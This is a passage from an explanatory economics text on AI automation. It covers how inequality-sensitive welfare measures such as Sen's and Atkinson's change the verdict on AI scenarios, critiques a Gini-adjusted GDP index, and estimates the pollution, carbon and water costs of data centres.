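In his 2024 paper on the economics of AI, Acemoglu expects AI to affect demographic groups more evenly than earlier automation did, and so to raise wage inequality less. He found no evidence that it would reduce wage inequality, and he expects it to widen the gap between income from capital and income from work. Wage inequality statistics could also be misleading. If AI cut the pay of accountants and programmers and left everyone else's unchanged, wage inequality would fall without anyone earning more.

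### Data that would separate the causes

Forecasters surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly AI would improve. Better data could narrow the disagreement about economic effects, because the possible causes of lower pay should show up differently in the data.

| Possible cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
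| Automation | The labour share falls in firms that automate, their output holds up or grows, and pay falls most for people whose tasks the machines took over |
| Imports | Output and employment fall together in industries with foreign competitors, including for workers whose tasks are not routine |
| Weaker unions | Pay falls in jobs that unions used to cover, though the tasks and output per hour stay the same |
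| Market power | Prices rise faster than costs, and profits grow without a matching rise in investment |
| A hiring slump after 2022 | Young people lose jobs in unexposed occupations too, and hiring recovers when borrowing becomes cheaper |

National totals can't show most of these patterns. Researchers need records that link each firm's purchases, and their dates, to the pay of each of its workers, including after they leave. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) uses such records from the Netherlands, where firms report their spending on automation services. Over the five years after a firm automated, its existing workers lost about 9% of one year's pay in total, mostly because some left and then spent time out of work.

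That loss is small compared with the falls in pay that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated for whole groups of American workers. Differences between the countries may explain part of the gap, since Dutch workers have stronger protection against dismissal. But a study of existing workers also leaves out anyone the firm would have hired had it not automated. To count them, researchers would need to follow everyone who might have applied, such as all the school leavers in a town, and compare towns whose employers automated early with similar towns whose employers automated late. The comparison would be most convincing if something unrelated to local demand, such as the order in which a supplier rolled out its software, decided which towns came first.

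## How far the verdict changes when distribution counts

GDP doesn't show who receives the income, but economists have measures that combine average income with its distribution. These can reverse the verdict on automation that moves a lot of income from workers to the owners of capital.

### Sen's measure

The Gini coefficient is the average income gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. Suppose a population has only two people, one with an income of $5,000 and the other with $45,000. If the same person can be picked twice, the gap is $40,000 half the time and zero the other half, so it averages $20,000. Twice the average income is $50,000, so the Gini coefficient is 0.4.

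Sen (1976), in *Real National Income*, proposed measuring welfare as average income multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. For the two families, this is $25,000 × 0.6, or $15,000. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives an equivalent formula, the average of the lower of two incomes picked at random. The lower income is $5,000 three times out of four and $45,000 once, which also averages $15,000. A rich person's extra dollar therefore counts only when the other person picked is at least as rich.

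### Atkinson's measure

In 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson asked what income, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. This is the equally distributed equivalent income. The answer depends on how much the person judging dislikes inequality, which Atkinson expressed as a parameter, ε (epsilon):

value of an income I = I^(1−ε) ÷ (1−ε), or log I when ε is 1

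The calculation converts each income to its value, averages the values and converts the average back to dollars. If ε is 0.5, the values are proportional to the square roots of the incomes. The square roots of $5,000 and $45,000 are about 70.7 and 212.1, which average 141.4, and squaring that average gives $20,000. The result is the geometric mean of the incomes if ε is 1, and the harmonic mean, which is one divided by the average of one over each income, if ε is 2.

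The American economist Arthur Okun proposed a way to find out which value someone holds. In 1975 he imagined carrying money from a rich family to poor ones in a leaky bucket, and asked how much leakage people would accept. The leak stands for administrative costs and weaker incentives to work. For small transfers:

largest acceptable leak = 1 − (poorer income ÷ richer income)^ε

| Parameter ε | Equally distributed equivalent income of the two families | Largest acceptable leak |
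|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25,000 | 0% |
| 0.5 | $20,000 | 67% |
| 1 | $15,000 | 89% |
| 2 | $9,000 | 99% |

Okun would have accepted a leak of 60%. Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017) calculate in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* that this implies a parameter of about 0.43.

The median, the income of the person in the middle, needs no parameter, but it can rise while some people lose badly.

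### Scoring the Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled the American economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. (Jones is Charles Jones, whose welfare measure was described earlier.) They compare three scenarios with a path without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does about half of the tasks that cognitive workers did in 2025 and more than doubles productivity on them. It does 90% of that work without a person and creates no new tasks for people. By 2030, GDP is 32.4% above the path without AI, and the labour share has fallen from 60% to 45.2%.

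The scenarios are not forecasts, and the paper attaches no probabilities to them. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. About 10% of the American adults the company surveyed held views in line with that scenario. Anthropic sells AI, which could bias the scenarios in either direction, since a company might want to advertise the technology's power or play down its harm.

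The score for the extreme scenario is based on a hypothetical population of 100 people with an average income of $100,000. Ninety workers share all the labour income equally, ten owners share all the capital income equally, and there are no transfers.

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $10 million | $13.24 million | +32.4% |
| Each worker | $66,667 | $66,494 | −0.3% |
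| Each owner | $400,000 | $725,552 | +81.4% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.300 | 0.448 | |
| Sen's measure | $70,000 | $73,085 | +4.4% |
| Atkinson's measure, ε = 1 | $79,749 | $84,444 | +5.9% |
| Atkinson's measure, ε = 2 | $72,727 | $73,138 | +0.6% |
| Median income | $66,667 | $66,494 | −0.3% |

The steps for the extreme scenario are:

- **Incomes:** Workers receive 45.2% of $13.24 million, or $5.98 million, which is $66,494 each. Owners receive the other $7.26 million.
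- **Sen:** With two groups whose members have equal incomes, the Gini coefficient is the richer group's share of income minus its share of the population. Here that is 0.548 − 0.1 = 0.448, and $132,400 × (1 − 0.448) = $73,085.
- **Atkinson, ε = 1:** $66,494^0.9 × $725,552^0.1 = $84,444.
- **Atkinson, ε = 2:** 1 ÷ (0.9/$66,494 + 0.1/$725,552) = $73,138.

The median income is a worker's, because 90 of the 100 people are workers. It falls, but by too little to mean much. Korinek and colleagues' own table has labour income rising 0.5%, because they add up wage bills instead of multiplying GDP by the labour share. By either method, workers get almost none of the 32.4% rise in output.

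The same calculation for the other two scenarios gives these changes.

| Measure | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | +1.1% | +4.9% | +15.2% |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | +0.8% | +2.9% | +5.9% |
| Sen | +0.7% | +2.3% | +4.4% |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | +0.6% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Median | +0.6% | +1.3% | −0.3% |

The extreme scenario is about four times as good as the substantial one by GDP, but worse by the median. With Atkinson's measure, the two tie when the inequality-aversion parameter is about 1.5, so people who agree on every economic fact could still prefer different scenarios.

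### When workers are not all alike

The example gives every worker the same income, so it doesn't show the largest losses. Korinek and colleagues classify 62.4% of workers as being in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work. In the extreme scenario, these workers' wages end up 11.5% below the no-automation path, while wages in all other occupations, such as construction and care, end up 33.6% above it. Unemployment is 11.9% instead of 3.8%.

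The example can include distribution with 1,000 people, 100 of them owners. I assume the owners pay for a $20,000 benefit to each unemployed person.

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive jobs | 540 people at $69,284 | 424 people at $61,316 |
| Other jobs | 326 people at $69,284 | 369 people at $92,563 |
| Unemployed | 34 people at $20,000 | 107 people at $20,000 |
| Owners, after paying for benefits | 100 people at $393,200 | 100 people at $704,152 |

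Average income still rises by about 33%, but the other measures look much worse than before. Atkinson's measure rises by only about 2% if the parameter is 1 and falls by about 12% if it is 2. Sen's measure falls by about 5%. The median falls by 11.5%, because cognitive workers and the unemployed together make up 531 of the 1,000 people.

These results depend heavily on the benefit. If the unemployed had no income, Atkinson's measure would be zero for any parameter of 1 or more, however rich everyone else was. The measure is therefore very sensitive to how a survey records the lowest incomes.

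These results describe 2030, when workers in the model are still moving between occupations. In the long run, all workers in the model earn the same wage, which is typically higher because of AI. But the model doesn't track individual workers, and anyone who changes occupation immediately earns the new occupation's full wage, so it leaves out some of the losses that displaced workers usually suffer.

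### The supply of capital and who owns it

The verdict also depends on how much extra capital people supply when its return rises. Korinek and colleagues assume that people supply 3% more capital for each 1% rise in the rental rate, the yearly price of using a machine. That is half the response in Moll and colleagues' model of automation and wealth, but larger than the response that five years of saving at historical rates would produce. The next table returns to the simpler example with 90 identical workers.

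| Extra capital for each 1% rise in the rental rate | GDP | Each worker's income | Atkinson, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −16.7% | −10.1% |
| 3% | +32.4% | −0.3% | +5.9% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +7.2% | +13.1% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +17.3% | +22.6% |

GDP rises by at least a fifth in every row, while workers' incomes may fall or rise by a sixth. As in the task model described earlier, workers gain only if capital is plentiful enough.

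The example exaggerates the divide between workers and owners of capital, because many American workers own shares through their pensions. If the 90 workers owned a fifth of the capital, their incomes would rise by 9.3% in the extreme scenario instead of falling slightly.

### What it would take to share the gain

Each worker would need $88,267 to gain the same 32.4% as the economy, which is $21,773 more than the scenario gives them. For 90 workers, the total is $1.96 million, about 60% of the $3.26 million that the owners gain. After transferring that amount, each owner would still have $529,600, also 32.4% more than without AI. Sen's measure, Atkinson's measure and the median would then all rise by 32.4%, because each rises in proportion when all incomes grow by the same percentage. If half the money were lost in the transfer, workers would still gain about 16%.

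This arithmetic assumes that the transfer doesn't reduce output. A flat tax on capital income would have to take 27% of it to raise $1.96 million. Owners' return after depreciation would fall from 8.3% to about 4.7%, below the 6.5% they would have earned without AI. In the model, people hold more capital only when its return is higher, so they would build less of it and GDP would rise by less than 32.4%. Giving workers shares in the capital would avoid taxing its returns, but somebody would have to give up or pay for the shares.

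Depreciation leaves less to share. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital loses 5% of its value a year, and the capital stock is 56% larger in the extreme scenario. Net domestic product therefore rises by about 27%. Giving everyone the same 27% gain would take about 73% of the owners' gain after depreciation.

Korinek and colleagues also considered a smaller goal, keeping cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI. This would take about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare (the American public pension and health insurance for older people) combined. The extreme scenario therefore passes the compensation test described earlier, but Korinek and colleagues note that transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent. The test is much harder to pass when GDP grows less. If AI has the capabilities of the substantial scenario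 but displaces workers as severely as in the extreme one, and capital is scarce, GDP rises by 7.2% and compensation would use up 84% of the gain.

### The Gini-Adjusted GDP index

Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposed an index meant to warn governments when automation raises GDP without benefiting most people. It takes Sen's measure, applies it to GDP per person, and also divides by consumer prices:

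index = (1 − Gini) × real GDP per person ÷ consumer price index, relative to its 2010 value

Kandasamy applied the index to the G7 countries from 2010 to 2026. In all seven, GDP per person stayed above the index, and the gap widened after 2022. The gap was largest in the United States, while the index was nearly flat in Japan and Italy. Kandasamy interprets the gap as the harm from rising inequality and living costs, which GDP does not capture.

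Most of the gap probably comes from a mistake in the formula. Real GDP per person is already corrected for inflation, so dividing it by consumer prices removes inflation twice. Kandasamy replies that the two corrections cover different goods, since the first uses the prices of what a country produces and the second uses the prices of what households buy. That difference did matter when energy prices jumped in 2021–2023. But it justifies using the second correction instead of the first, not both. That means dividing GDP in current dollars by consumer prices.

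For example, suppose output and inequality stay the same while a country's output prices rise by 10% and its consumer prices rise by 12%. The country's income now buys 1.8% less for households (1.10 ÷ 1.12 = 0.982), but the index falls by 10.7%.

The error is large compared with the effect of inequality. The American Gini coefficient rose from 0.400 to 0.418, which lowers the index by 3%. Consumer prices rose by 24.6% between January 2019 and March 2026, so the second price correction lowers it by about 20%. Kandasamy expected the choice of price index to matter less than inequality, but had not tested this by calculating the index with a single correction. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026), a companion paper published a month later, keeps the double correction as a deliberate choice.

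The mistake also undermines the index as a warning system. Kandasamy sets an illustrative alarm at 0.85, 15% below the 2010 level. If prices rose by 2% a year, a country where real GDP per person and inequality never changed would set off the alarm within nine years. If real GDP per person also grew by 2% a year, the index would never rise.

Double counting may explain why the gap widened in all seven countries after 2022, since inflation surged just as companies began to adopt generative AI. Kandasamy acknowledges that the timing doesn't show that AI caused the change, and mentions the after-effects of Covid. Even a correctly calculated gap would need to be compared with what would have happened without automation. The job losses directly attributed to AI are also a small share of the total. American employers blamed AI for 54,836 announced job cuts in 2025, up from 4,247 in 2023, but only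 4.5% of all cuts announced in 2025. Employers choose which reason to give, and the survey added AI as a category only in May 2023.

The same paper's comparison with Scandinavia is more useful. Denmark has 274 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers and Sweden has 343, compared with 295 in the United States. Yet Denmark and Sweden both have Gini coefficients below 0.29. Denmark spends 2.05% of GDP on helping people back into work, and the United States spends 0.10%. The comparison shows that heavy use of robots doesn't have to come with American levels of inequality, though two countries aren't enough to prove that such spending keeps inequality low.

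Without the extra division by prices, the index is Sen's measure applied to GDP per person. Governments could publish it now, although Gini figures come out later than GDP figures.

### Who should choose the weight

Atkinson's parameter is a value judgement, and *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) describes it as the inequality aversion of "the judge". Using GDP amounts to choosing a parameter of 0. In the extreme scenario, a parameter of 1 makes a dollar for a worker worth about 11 times as much as a dollar for an owner, and a parameter of 2 makes it worth about 119 times.

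The choice of measure often matters little. Gaspar and colleagues found that, across 139 countries, changes in average income accounted for most of the movement in Atkinson's measure between 2003 and 2015, even with an inequality-aversion parameter of 2. This supports the view that GDP is a good enough guide in ordinary times. But the choice can change how countries rank, as these figures for 2015 show.

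| Income per person | United States | Sweden | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $24,128 | $18,495 | $18,176 |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | $20,880 | $17,470 | $16,373 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1.5 | $14,404 | $15,478 | $13,141 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | $7,985 | $14,102 | $10,623 |

The steep drop for the United States as the parameter rises from 1.5 to 2 may come from a few very low reported incomes, which dominate the result when the parameter is high.

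Asking the public doesn't settle the matter, because people's answers depend on the question. Gaspar and colleagues describe a survey of 3,000 Finnish adults by Pirttilä and Uusitalo. Fewer than 30% supported a transfer from the richest tenth to the poorest tenth if half the money would be lost, which implies a typical inequality-aversion parameter below 0.5. When the same people chose between whole distributions of income, their answers implied a parameter of 3 or more.

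Researchers can also infer these values from the taxes and benefits that countries already have. Bargain and others did this for 17 European countries and the United States, and found values below 1 for the United States and most of southern Europe, around 1 for Britain, and between 1 and 3 for Belgium and Scandinavia. But a tax system reflects lobbying and old compromises as well as what voters think is fair. Using it to judge automation would also favour whatever redistribution a country already does, when the question may be whether to do more.

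The World Bank tracks a "prosperity gap", the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach $25 a day. Someone on $5 a day counts as 5 and someone on $50 counts as 0.5. Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures*, show that this gap is inversely proportional to the harmonic mean of incomes. It therefore ranks countries exactly as Atkinson's measure does with an inequality-aversion parameter of 2. By using it, the World Bank has already chosen how much weight to give inequality, though the gap's definition doesn't make this obvious. Kraay and colleagues chose the measure partly because it is simple. Simplicity is a reasonable basis for choosing a measure people will use, but a poor one for deciding how much inequality matters.

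Elected governments have a better claim than statisticians to choose the value, because the choice is about fairness rather than measurement. But they could be tempted to pick whichever value flatters their record. Statistical offices could guard against this by publishing the value at which the verdict changes, and the same approach would help with the HDI's weights. The verdict changes at about 1.5 for the two larger Anthropic scenarios, and voters could then argue about whether their own value is higher or lower.

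## How large the environmental cost is

Automation could raise everyone's income by the same percentage and still leave people worse off if it polluted the air they breathe. In the Marlow Broadband example, the figure of $50,000 a year for damage from the extra smoke was a guess. Economists can improve on it by estimating a price for pollution and multiplying it by the quantity, as they do when they value bread.

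### Putting a price on smoke

The standard formula is:

damage = tonnes emitted × damage done by one more tonne

Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, estimated the damage done by air pollution from every American industry. Their computer model converts emissions into pollution levels in each county, then into deaths, illness and lost crops, and finally into dollars. They ran it with the actual emissions of 2002, then ran it again with one more ton of one pollutant at one place. The increase in national damage was the price of a ton emitted there. They repeated this for six pollutants at 10,000 sources, which gave them 60,000 prices. The prices vary by place because a ton emitted upwind of a city does more harm than a ton emitted in an empty valley.

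Two adjustments prevent double counting. The first is to subtract from GDP only the harm outside the market, such as illness. If smoke from a power station ruins a farmer's berries, GDP already falls because the farmer sells fewer of them. The second is to deduct any amount the polluter has already paid for the harm. If a company buys permits at $80 a tonne and each tonne does $190 of damage, its accounts leave out only the remaining $110.

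Early deaths account for most of the damage, and for 94% of it at coal-fired power stations. The results therefore depend heavily on the value of a statistical life (VSL), which Muller and his co-authors set at $6 million for an average worker and lowered for older people, who have fewer years left.

### Industries that did more damage than they added value

Air pollution from American industries did $184 billion of damage in 2002, in 2000 prices. Coal-fired power stations caused $53 billion of it. The table divides each industry's damage by its value added, so a figure above 1 means the damage was larger than the value added.

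| Industry | Main estimate | VSL of $2 million | Same VSL ($6 million) at every age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning solid waste | 6.7 | 2.3 | 16.8 |
| Oil-fired power | 5.1 | 1.8 | 13.1 |
| Sewage treatment | 4.7 | 1.6 | 12.1 |
| Coal-fired power | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Livestock | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Trucking | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

The ranking barely changes between columns, but the conclusion about coal does. At a VSL of $2 million, coal-fired power was worth slightly more than the harm it did.

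Muller and colleagues conclude from ratios above 1 that the permitted emissions were too high. By their estimate, sulphur rules that balanced the cost of cleaning up against the harm would have cut the damage from coal plants by more than 80%. A ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the country should close the industry, because the price applies to the last ton, and closing every coal plant in 2002 would have made electricity far more expensive. Sewage fees also don't capture everything that sewage treatment is worth.

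These figures leave out climate change. Including it raised coal's ratio from 2.2 to 2.8, at a carbon price of only $7.40 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Recent official estimates of that price are many times higher, and they matter a great deal for data centres.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. One TWh is a million megawatt-hours (MWh). Data centres accounted for about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030.

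Estimates of how much electricity data centers use in the United States vary widely. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) counted the servers that manufacturers ship and estimated how much power each draws. They put use at 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and projected that it would grow 22%, to about 234 TWh, in 2025. McCarthy, writing for the news site Canary Media, reports an Energy Institute figure of nearly 313 TWh for 2025.

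Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, arrived at 251 TWh from records of about 2,800 separate facilities. For each one he calculated:

electricity = computing power × overhead × 8,760 hours × load factor

Overhead is the facility's total power divided by the power its computers use, so it covers cooling. The 55% load factor allows for machines that are idle or not yet installed. A facility with 100 megawatts of computers and an overhead of 1.3 would use 100 × 1.3 × 8,760 hours × 0.55, or about 626,000 MWh a year.

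### From terawatt-hours to dollars

To price the carbon, Muller used the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of all the future harm, anywhere in the world, from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. His main figure is about $190. The calculation for 2025 runs as follows:

1. **Electricity:** 251 TWh is 251 million MWh.
2. **Carbon:** Muller's totals imply about 0.42 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, or 105 million tonnes.
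3. **Climate damage:** 105 million tonnes × $190 = $20.0 billion.
4. **Local air pollution:** 251 million MWh × $18.30 = $4.6 billion, mostly from fine particles that shorten lives.
5. **Total:** $24.6 billion, or $98 per MWh.

The industry that includes data processing and hosting added $544 billion of value in 2024, the latest figure Muller had.

| Price per tonne of carbon dioxide | Climate damage | Total damage | Share of the industry's value added |
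|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $4.6 billion | 0.8% |
| $50 | $5.3 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.8% |
| $190 | $20.0 billion | $24.6 billion | 4.5% |

Both positive prices come from the Biden administration, the lower one from 2021 and the higher one from 2023. Much of the gap comes from the different rates used to discount harm to future people. Damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth $138 today at a discount rate of 2%, but $52 at 3%. The carbon price would have to reach about $5,100 a tonne before the damage equalled the industry's value added, so data centres do far less damage relative to their value added than coal plants did in 2002.

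The comparison looks much worse in some states. The damage from North Dakota's data centres is 5.5 times the value the industry adds there, while California has 37% of the industry's value added and 2% of its damage. That probably reflects accounting more than waste, because companies can record income in California from servers that run elsewhere. But location does affect the damage itself, since a megawatt-hour does $152 of harm in Iowa and $66 in Oregon, where the grid is cleaner.

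The total includes cryptocurrency mining, which has nothing to do with automation but uses a fifth of the electricity and causes a quarter of the damage. It leaves out chip manufacturing and building construction. It also assumes that data centres draw on the average mix of power stations in their region. New demand may instead keep an old coal plant open, and coal emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh. Regional averages also miss on-site generators, which more developers are planning because grid connections are slow. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center created a cross-state air pollution hotspot* (2026) describes one such site.

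Marlow's software uses an extra $200,000 of electricity a year, or about 1,500 MWh at the average commercial price of $134 per MWh. At $98 of damage per MWh, the total is about $146,000, nearly three times the original guess, though at the $50 carbon price it is only about $59,000. The higher figure is 7% of the $2.1 million rise in real GDP. But if none of the agents had found work, real GDP would not have risen, and the pollution would have caused a net loss.

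### Damage compared with AI's benefits

Muller assumed that AI uses 15% of data centres' electricity and therefore causes $3.7 billion of the damage. If AI raises American GDP by 0.5%, or roughly $150 billion, the damage equals 2.4% of the gain. If it raises GDP by only 0.1%, the damage equals 12% of the gain. The damage would exceed the gain only if AI added less than about 0.012% to GDP.

The 15% estimate of AI's share is probably out of date, since electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. If AI's share were half, the damage would be about $12 billion. That would be 8% of a 0.5% boost to GDP, and about 7% of the $172 billion that Americans' survey answers implied they gained from generative AI tools, though that estimate is shaky for the reasons described earlier.

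The environmental cost should grow. Smith and colleagues project that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, within a range of 521 to 843, with AI servers using 55% of it. At today's $98 of damage per MWh, those servers would cause about $35 billion of damage a year, not counting their cooling. In the smallest of the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios, AI raises GDP by 1.6% in 2030, or about $480 billion at today's size of the economy, so the damage would equal roughly 7% of that gain.

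On these figures, GDP overstates the gain from AI because it omits the cost of pollution, but subtracting that cost rarely turns the gain into a loss. This conclusion is much more certain for the country as a whole than for particular places. The people who breathe the extra particles live in cities such as Houston and Chicago, and most of the climate damage falls on people abroad or not yet born. Like GDP, a national total that subtracts their losses from other people's income doesn't show who gains and who loses.

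### Water

Data centres evaporate water to cool their machines, and power stations use much more to make their electricity. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, cites Berkeley Lab's 2023 estimates that data centres consumed 17.4 billion gallons directly and 211 billion through electricity, together less than 1% of American water consumption. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes a Harvard study of 472 large facilities, which also found that most of the water, about three-quarters, went to electricity generation.

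If all 228 billion gallons cost $5 per 1,000, the bill would be about $1.1 billion, much less than the cost of the air pollution. Some of this cost isn't an externality, because companies already pay for the water they take. But a single national price makes little sense for water. According to the Pacific Institute (2026), a data centre may withdraw between 270 gallons and 3.9 million gallons a day, and developers are expanding into dry areas.

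Annual totals also miss the cost of supplying the hottest days, when a utility needs enough pipes and treatment plants to serve everyone at once. Danelski, reporting on research at the University of California, Riverside, gives the example of three technology companies that secured water for projects in Virginia, Louisiana and Indiana in February 2026. The infrastructure for the three will cost nearly $1 billion. That spending raises GDP, which doesn't measure whether other customers end up paying part of it through their bills.

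Higher local prices should be counted separately from environmental damage. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, found that data centres bring jobs and new businesses to an area, and also raise house prices, water withdrawals and, later, electricity prices. Extra rent should not be subtracted from output, because the landlord gains what the tenant loses. It redistributes income, like the price cut that moved income from Marlow's owners to its customers.

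### Savings elsewhere, and the extra consumption that cheap output brings

Supporters of AI argue that its electricity use is justified because AI can save energy in factories, buildings and power grids. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That equals about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit, since generating electricity takes more energy than the electricity contains. More importantly, the savings depend on companies adopting these uses widely, and an IEA survey found that energy companies lack the digital skills to do so.

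The opposing argument is that cheaper output leads people to consume more, and computing is the clearest example. Energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. Together, these figures imply at least 15 times as much work of a given kind. Answering all the world's ordinary internet searches with simple text queries to AI would take less than 4 TWh a year, so such queries aren't the main reason for the increase in electricity use. Generating video and running agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request.

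The same thing can happen across the whole economy. If AI makes people richer, they will buy more heating, travel and goods, which the IEA estimates could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. After the 3% saving, the net change would be between a 2% fall and a 1% rise, not counting the data centres' own use. Present evidence therefore doesn't settle whether AI will raise or lower energy demand. The IEA expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than any growth that AI causes, which suggests that the same AI could come with rising emissions in one country and falling emissions in another.

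### Accounts for natural assets

Subtracting damage from one year's output doesn't show whether a country is using up its forests, minerals or clean air. Alongside the ordinary accounts, the UN's System of Environmental-Economic Accounting (SEEA) tracks stocks of natural resources from year to year and records physical flows for each industry, such as tonnes of emissions and cubic metres of water. Johnston, the retired UN statistician, proposes showing each industry's greenhouse gas emissions beside its value added, and doing the same for each type of household spending.

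Tracing emissions to spending matters for automation because tables that assign them to whoever burns the fuel count the emissions from a data centre's electricity under power stations. In the 2011 study, the damage from the entire information sector rounded to zero. Only accounts that trace electricity to its users would show the environmental damage from software.

Official statisticians have been slow to put such figures into the main accounts. The Bureau of Economic Analysis began building environmental accounts in 1994, but Congress stopped the work. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international rulebook for GDP, goes somewhat further by counting the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production, like the wear of machines. The 2008 rules, as Singh (2025) summarises them, treated depletion as a change in a country's assets that had no effect on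 income.

Suppose a country has a GDP of $100 billion, its machines lose $15 billion of value, and it pumps gas worth $5 billion out of the ground. Its net domestic product would be $85 billion under the old rules and $80 billion under the new ones, which also subtract depletion. If the country then pumps more gas for data centres, GDP might rise by $3 billion and depletion by $2 billion, so net domestic product would rise by only $1 billion. The OECD's *Measuring Natural Resources in the National Accounts* expects statistical offices to publish growth in net domestic product as well as in GDP.

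Depletion covers only resources that production uses up. The country in the example would subtract the gas but not the harm from burning it, so the new rules would miss the $24.6 billion of damage from American data centres. The rules also leave out services that nature provides for free. In its wording for the new rules, the UN Statistics Division notes that GDP records crops but not the rainfall and pollination they need.

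Inclusive wealth is a more ambitious approach, which economists including Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta developed. It adds up everything a country can use to produce wellbeing in the future:

change in inclusive wealth = sum over assets of (change in quantity × shadow price)

Inclusive wealth is the total value of a country's assets, including machines, people's skills and health, and nature. Each asset is valued at its shadow price, which is the amount, expressed in money, that one more unit would add to wellbeing now and in the future. If inclusive wealth per person falls, the country is living partly at the expense of its future inhabitants.

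| Asset | Change in value |
|---|---|
| Machines, buildings and software, after wear | +$60 billion |
| Skills and health | −$20 billion |
| Forests, minerals, clean air and climate | −$25 billion |
| Inclusive wealth | +$15 billion |

Skills lose value because clerks can no longer earn what they used to, and neither GDP nor the new depletion rules would subtract this loss. If the country started with $5,000 billion of wealth, its total wealth rose by 0.3%, but the population grew by 0.5%, so wealth per person fell.

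The result depends heavily on the shadow prices. Doubling the value of nature's losses in the table would turn the $15 billion gain into a $10 billion loss. Adding the assets together also assumes that enough machines can make up for a lost forest or a hotter climate. Some critics reject that assumption and prefer to track nature separately in physical units.

Dasgupta's 2021 review for the British Treasury reported that produced assets per person, such as machines and buildings, doubled worldwide between 1992 and 2014, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%. World GDP rose substantially over that period.

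### Whether a pollution tax would make GDP a better guide

A tax equal to the environmental damage would make polluters pay for it. For American data centres, the tax would be about $80 per MWh for carbon and $18 for local air pollution, raising the average commercial price of electricity from $134 to $232 per MWh. Two computing tasks that each need one MWh can illustrate the effect, assuming that the labour and fuel used to generate each MWh would otherwise have produced $134 of something else.

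| | Task worth $150 | Task worth $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in GDP if the task runs | $16 | $166 |
| Pollution damage | $98 | $98 |
| Net benefit | −$82 | +$68 |
| Does it run without the tax? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it run with the tax? | No | Yes |

Without the tax, both tasks raise GDP, even though the cheaper one makes the country worse off. If the tax were in place, nobody would pay for the cheaper task, so a rise in GDP from computing would be much better evidence of a real gain.

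GDP would still overstate that gain. The $300 task adds $166 to GDP whether or not the tax exists, because the $98 of tax counts as part of the country's income. The same applies to emissions permits, which the 2025 rules treat as taxes on production, according to the OECD. But if the tax rate matched the damage, statisticians could easily correct GDP by subtracting the revenue.

A pollution tax also makes companies clean up, and GDP understates the benefit. A power station that fits a filter spends more to produce each unit of electricity, but GDP leaves out the longer lives of people downwind because that gain has no market price. *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy* estimates that US air-pollution damage fell from about 30% of output after the Second World War to under 10% in 2016. GDP grew faster than output minus damage before the Clean Air Act of 1970, and more slowly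 after it. Judging the Act by GDP growth alone would therefore miss much of its benefit.

American data centres are unlikely to face a federal carbon tax soon. *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* (Center on Global Energy Policy) reports that President Trump has ended the federal government's use of the social cost of carbon on the grounds that it is too uncertain. In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency also withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health (Tsai 2026, *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*). The social cost of carbon is uncertain, but ignoring it gives each tonne of emissions a price of zero, which is less defensible than either $50 or $190.

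Some costs would stay outside prices even with a well-designed tax. Carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it, so one rate can cover the whole country. Water would need a different charge in each river basin, and noise or habitat loss would need a different charge at each site. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also counts loss of privacy among AI's external costs, and notes that nobody may know whose privacy has been lost until someone misuses the data.

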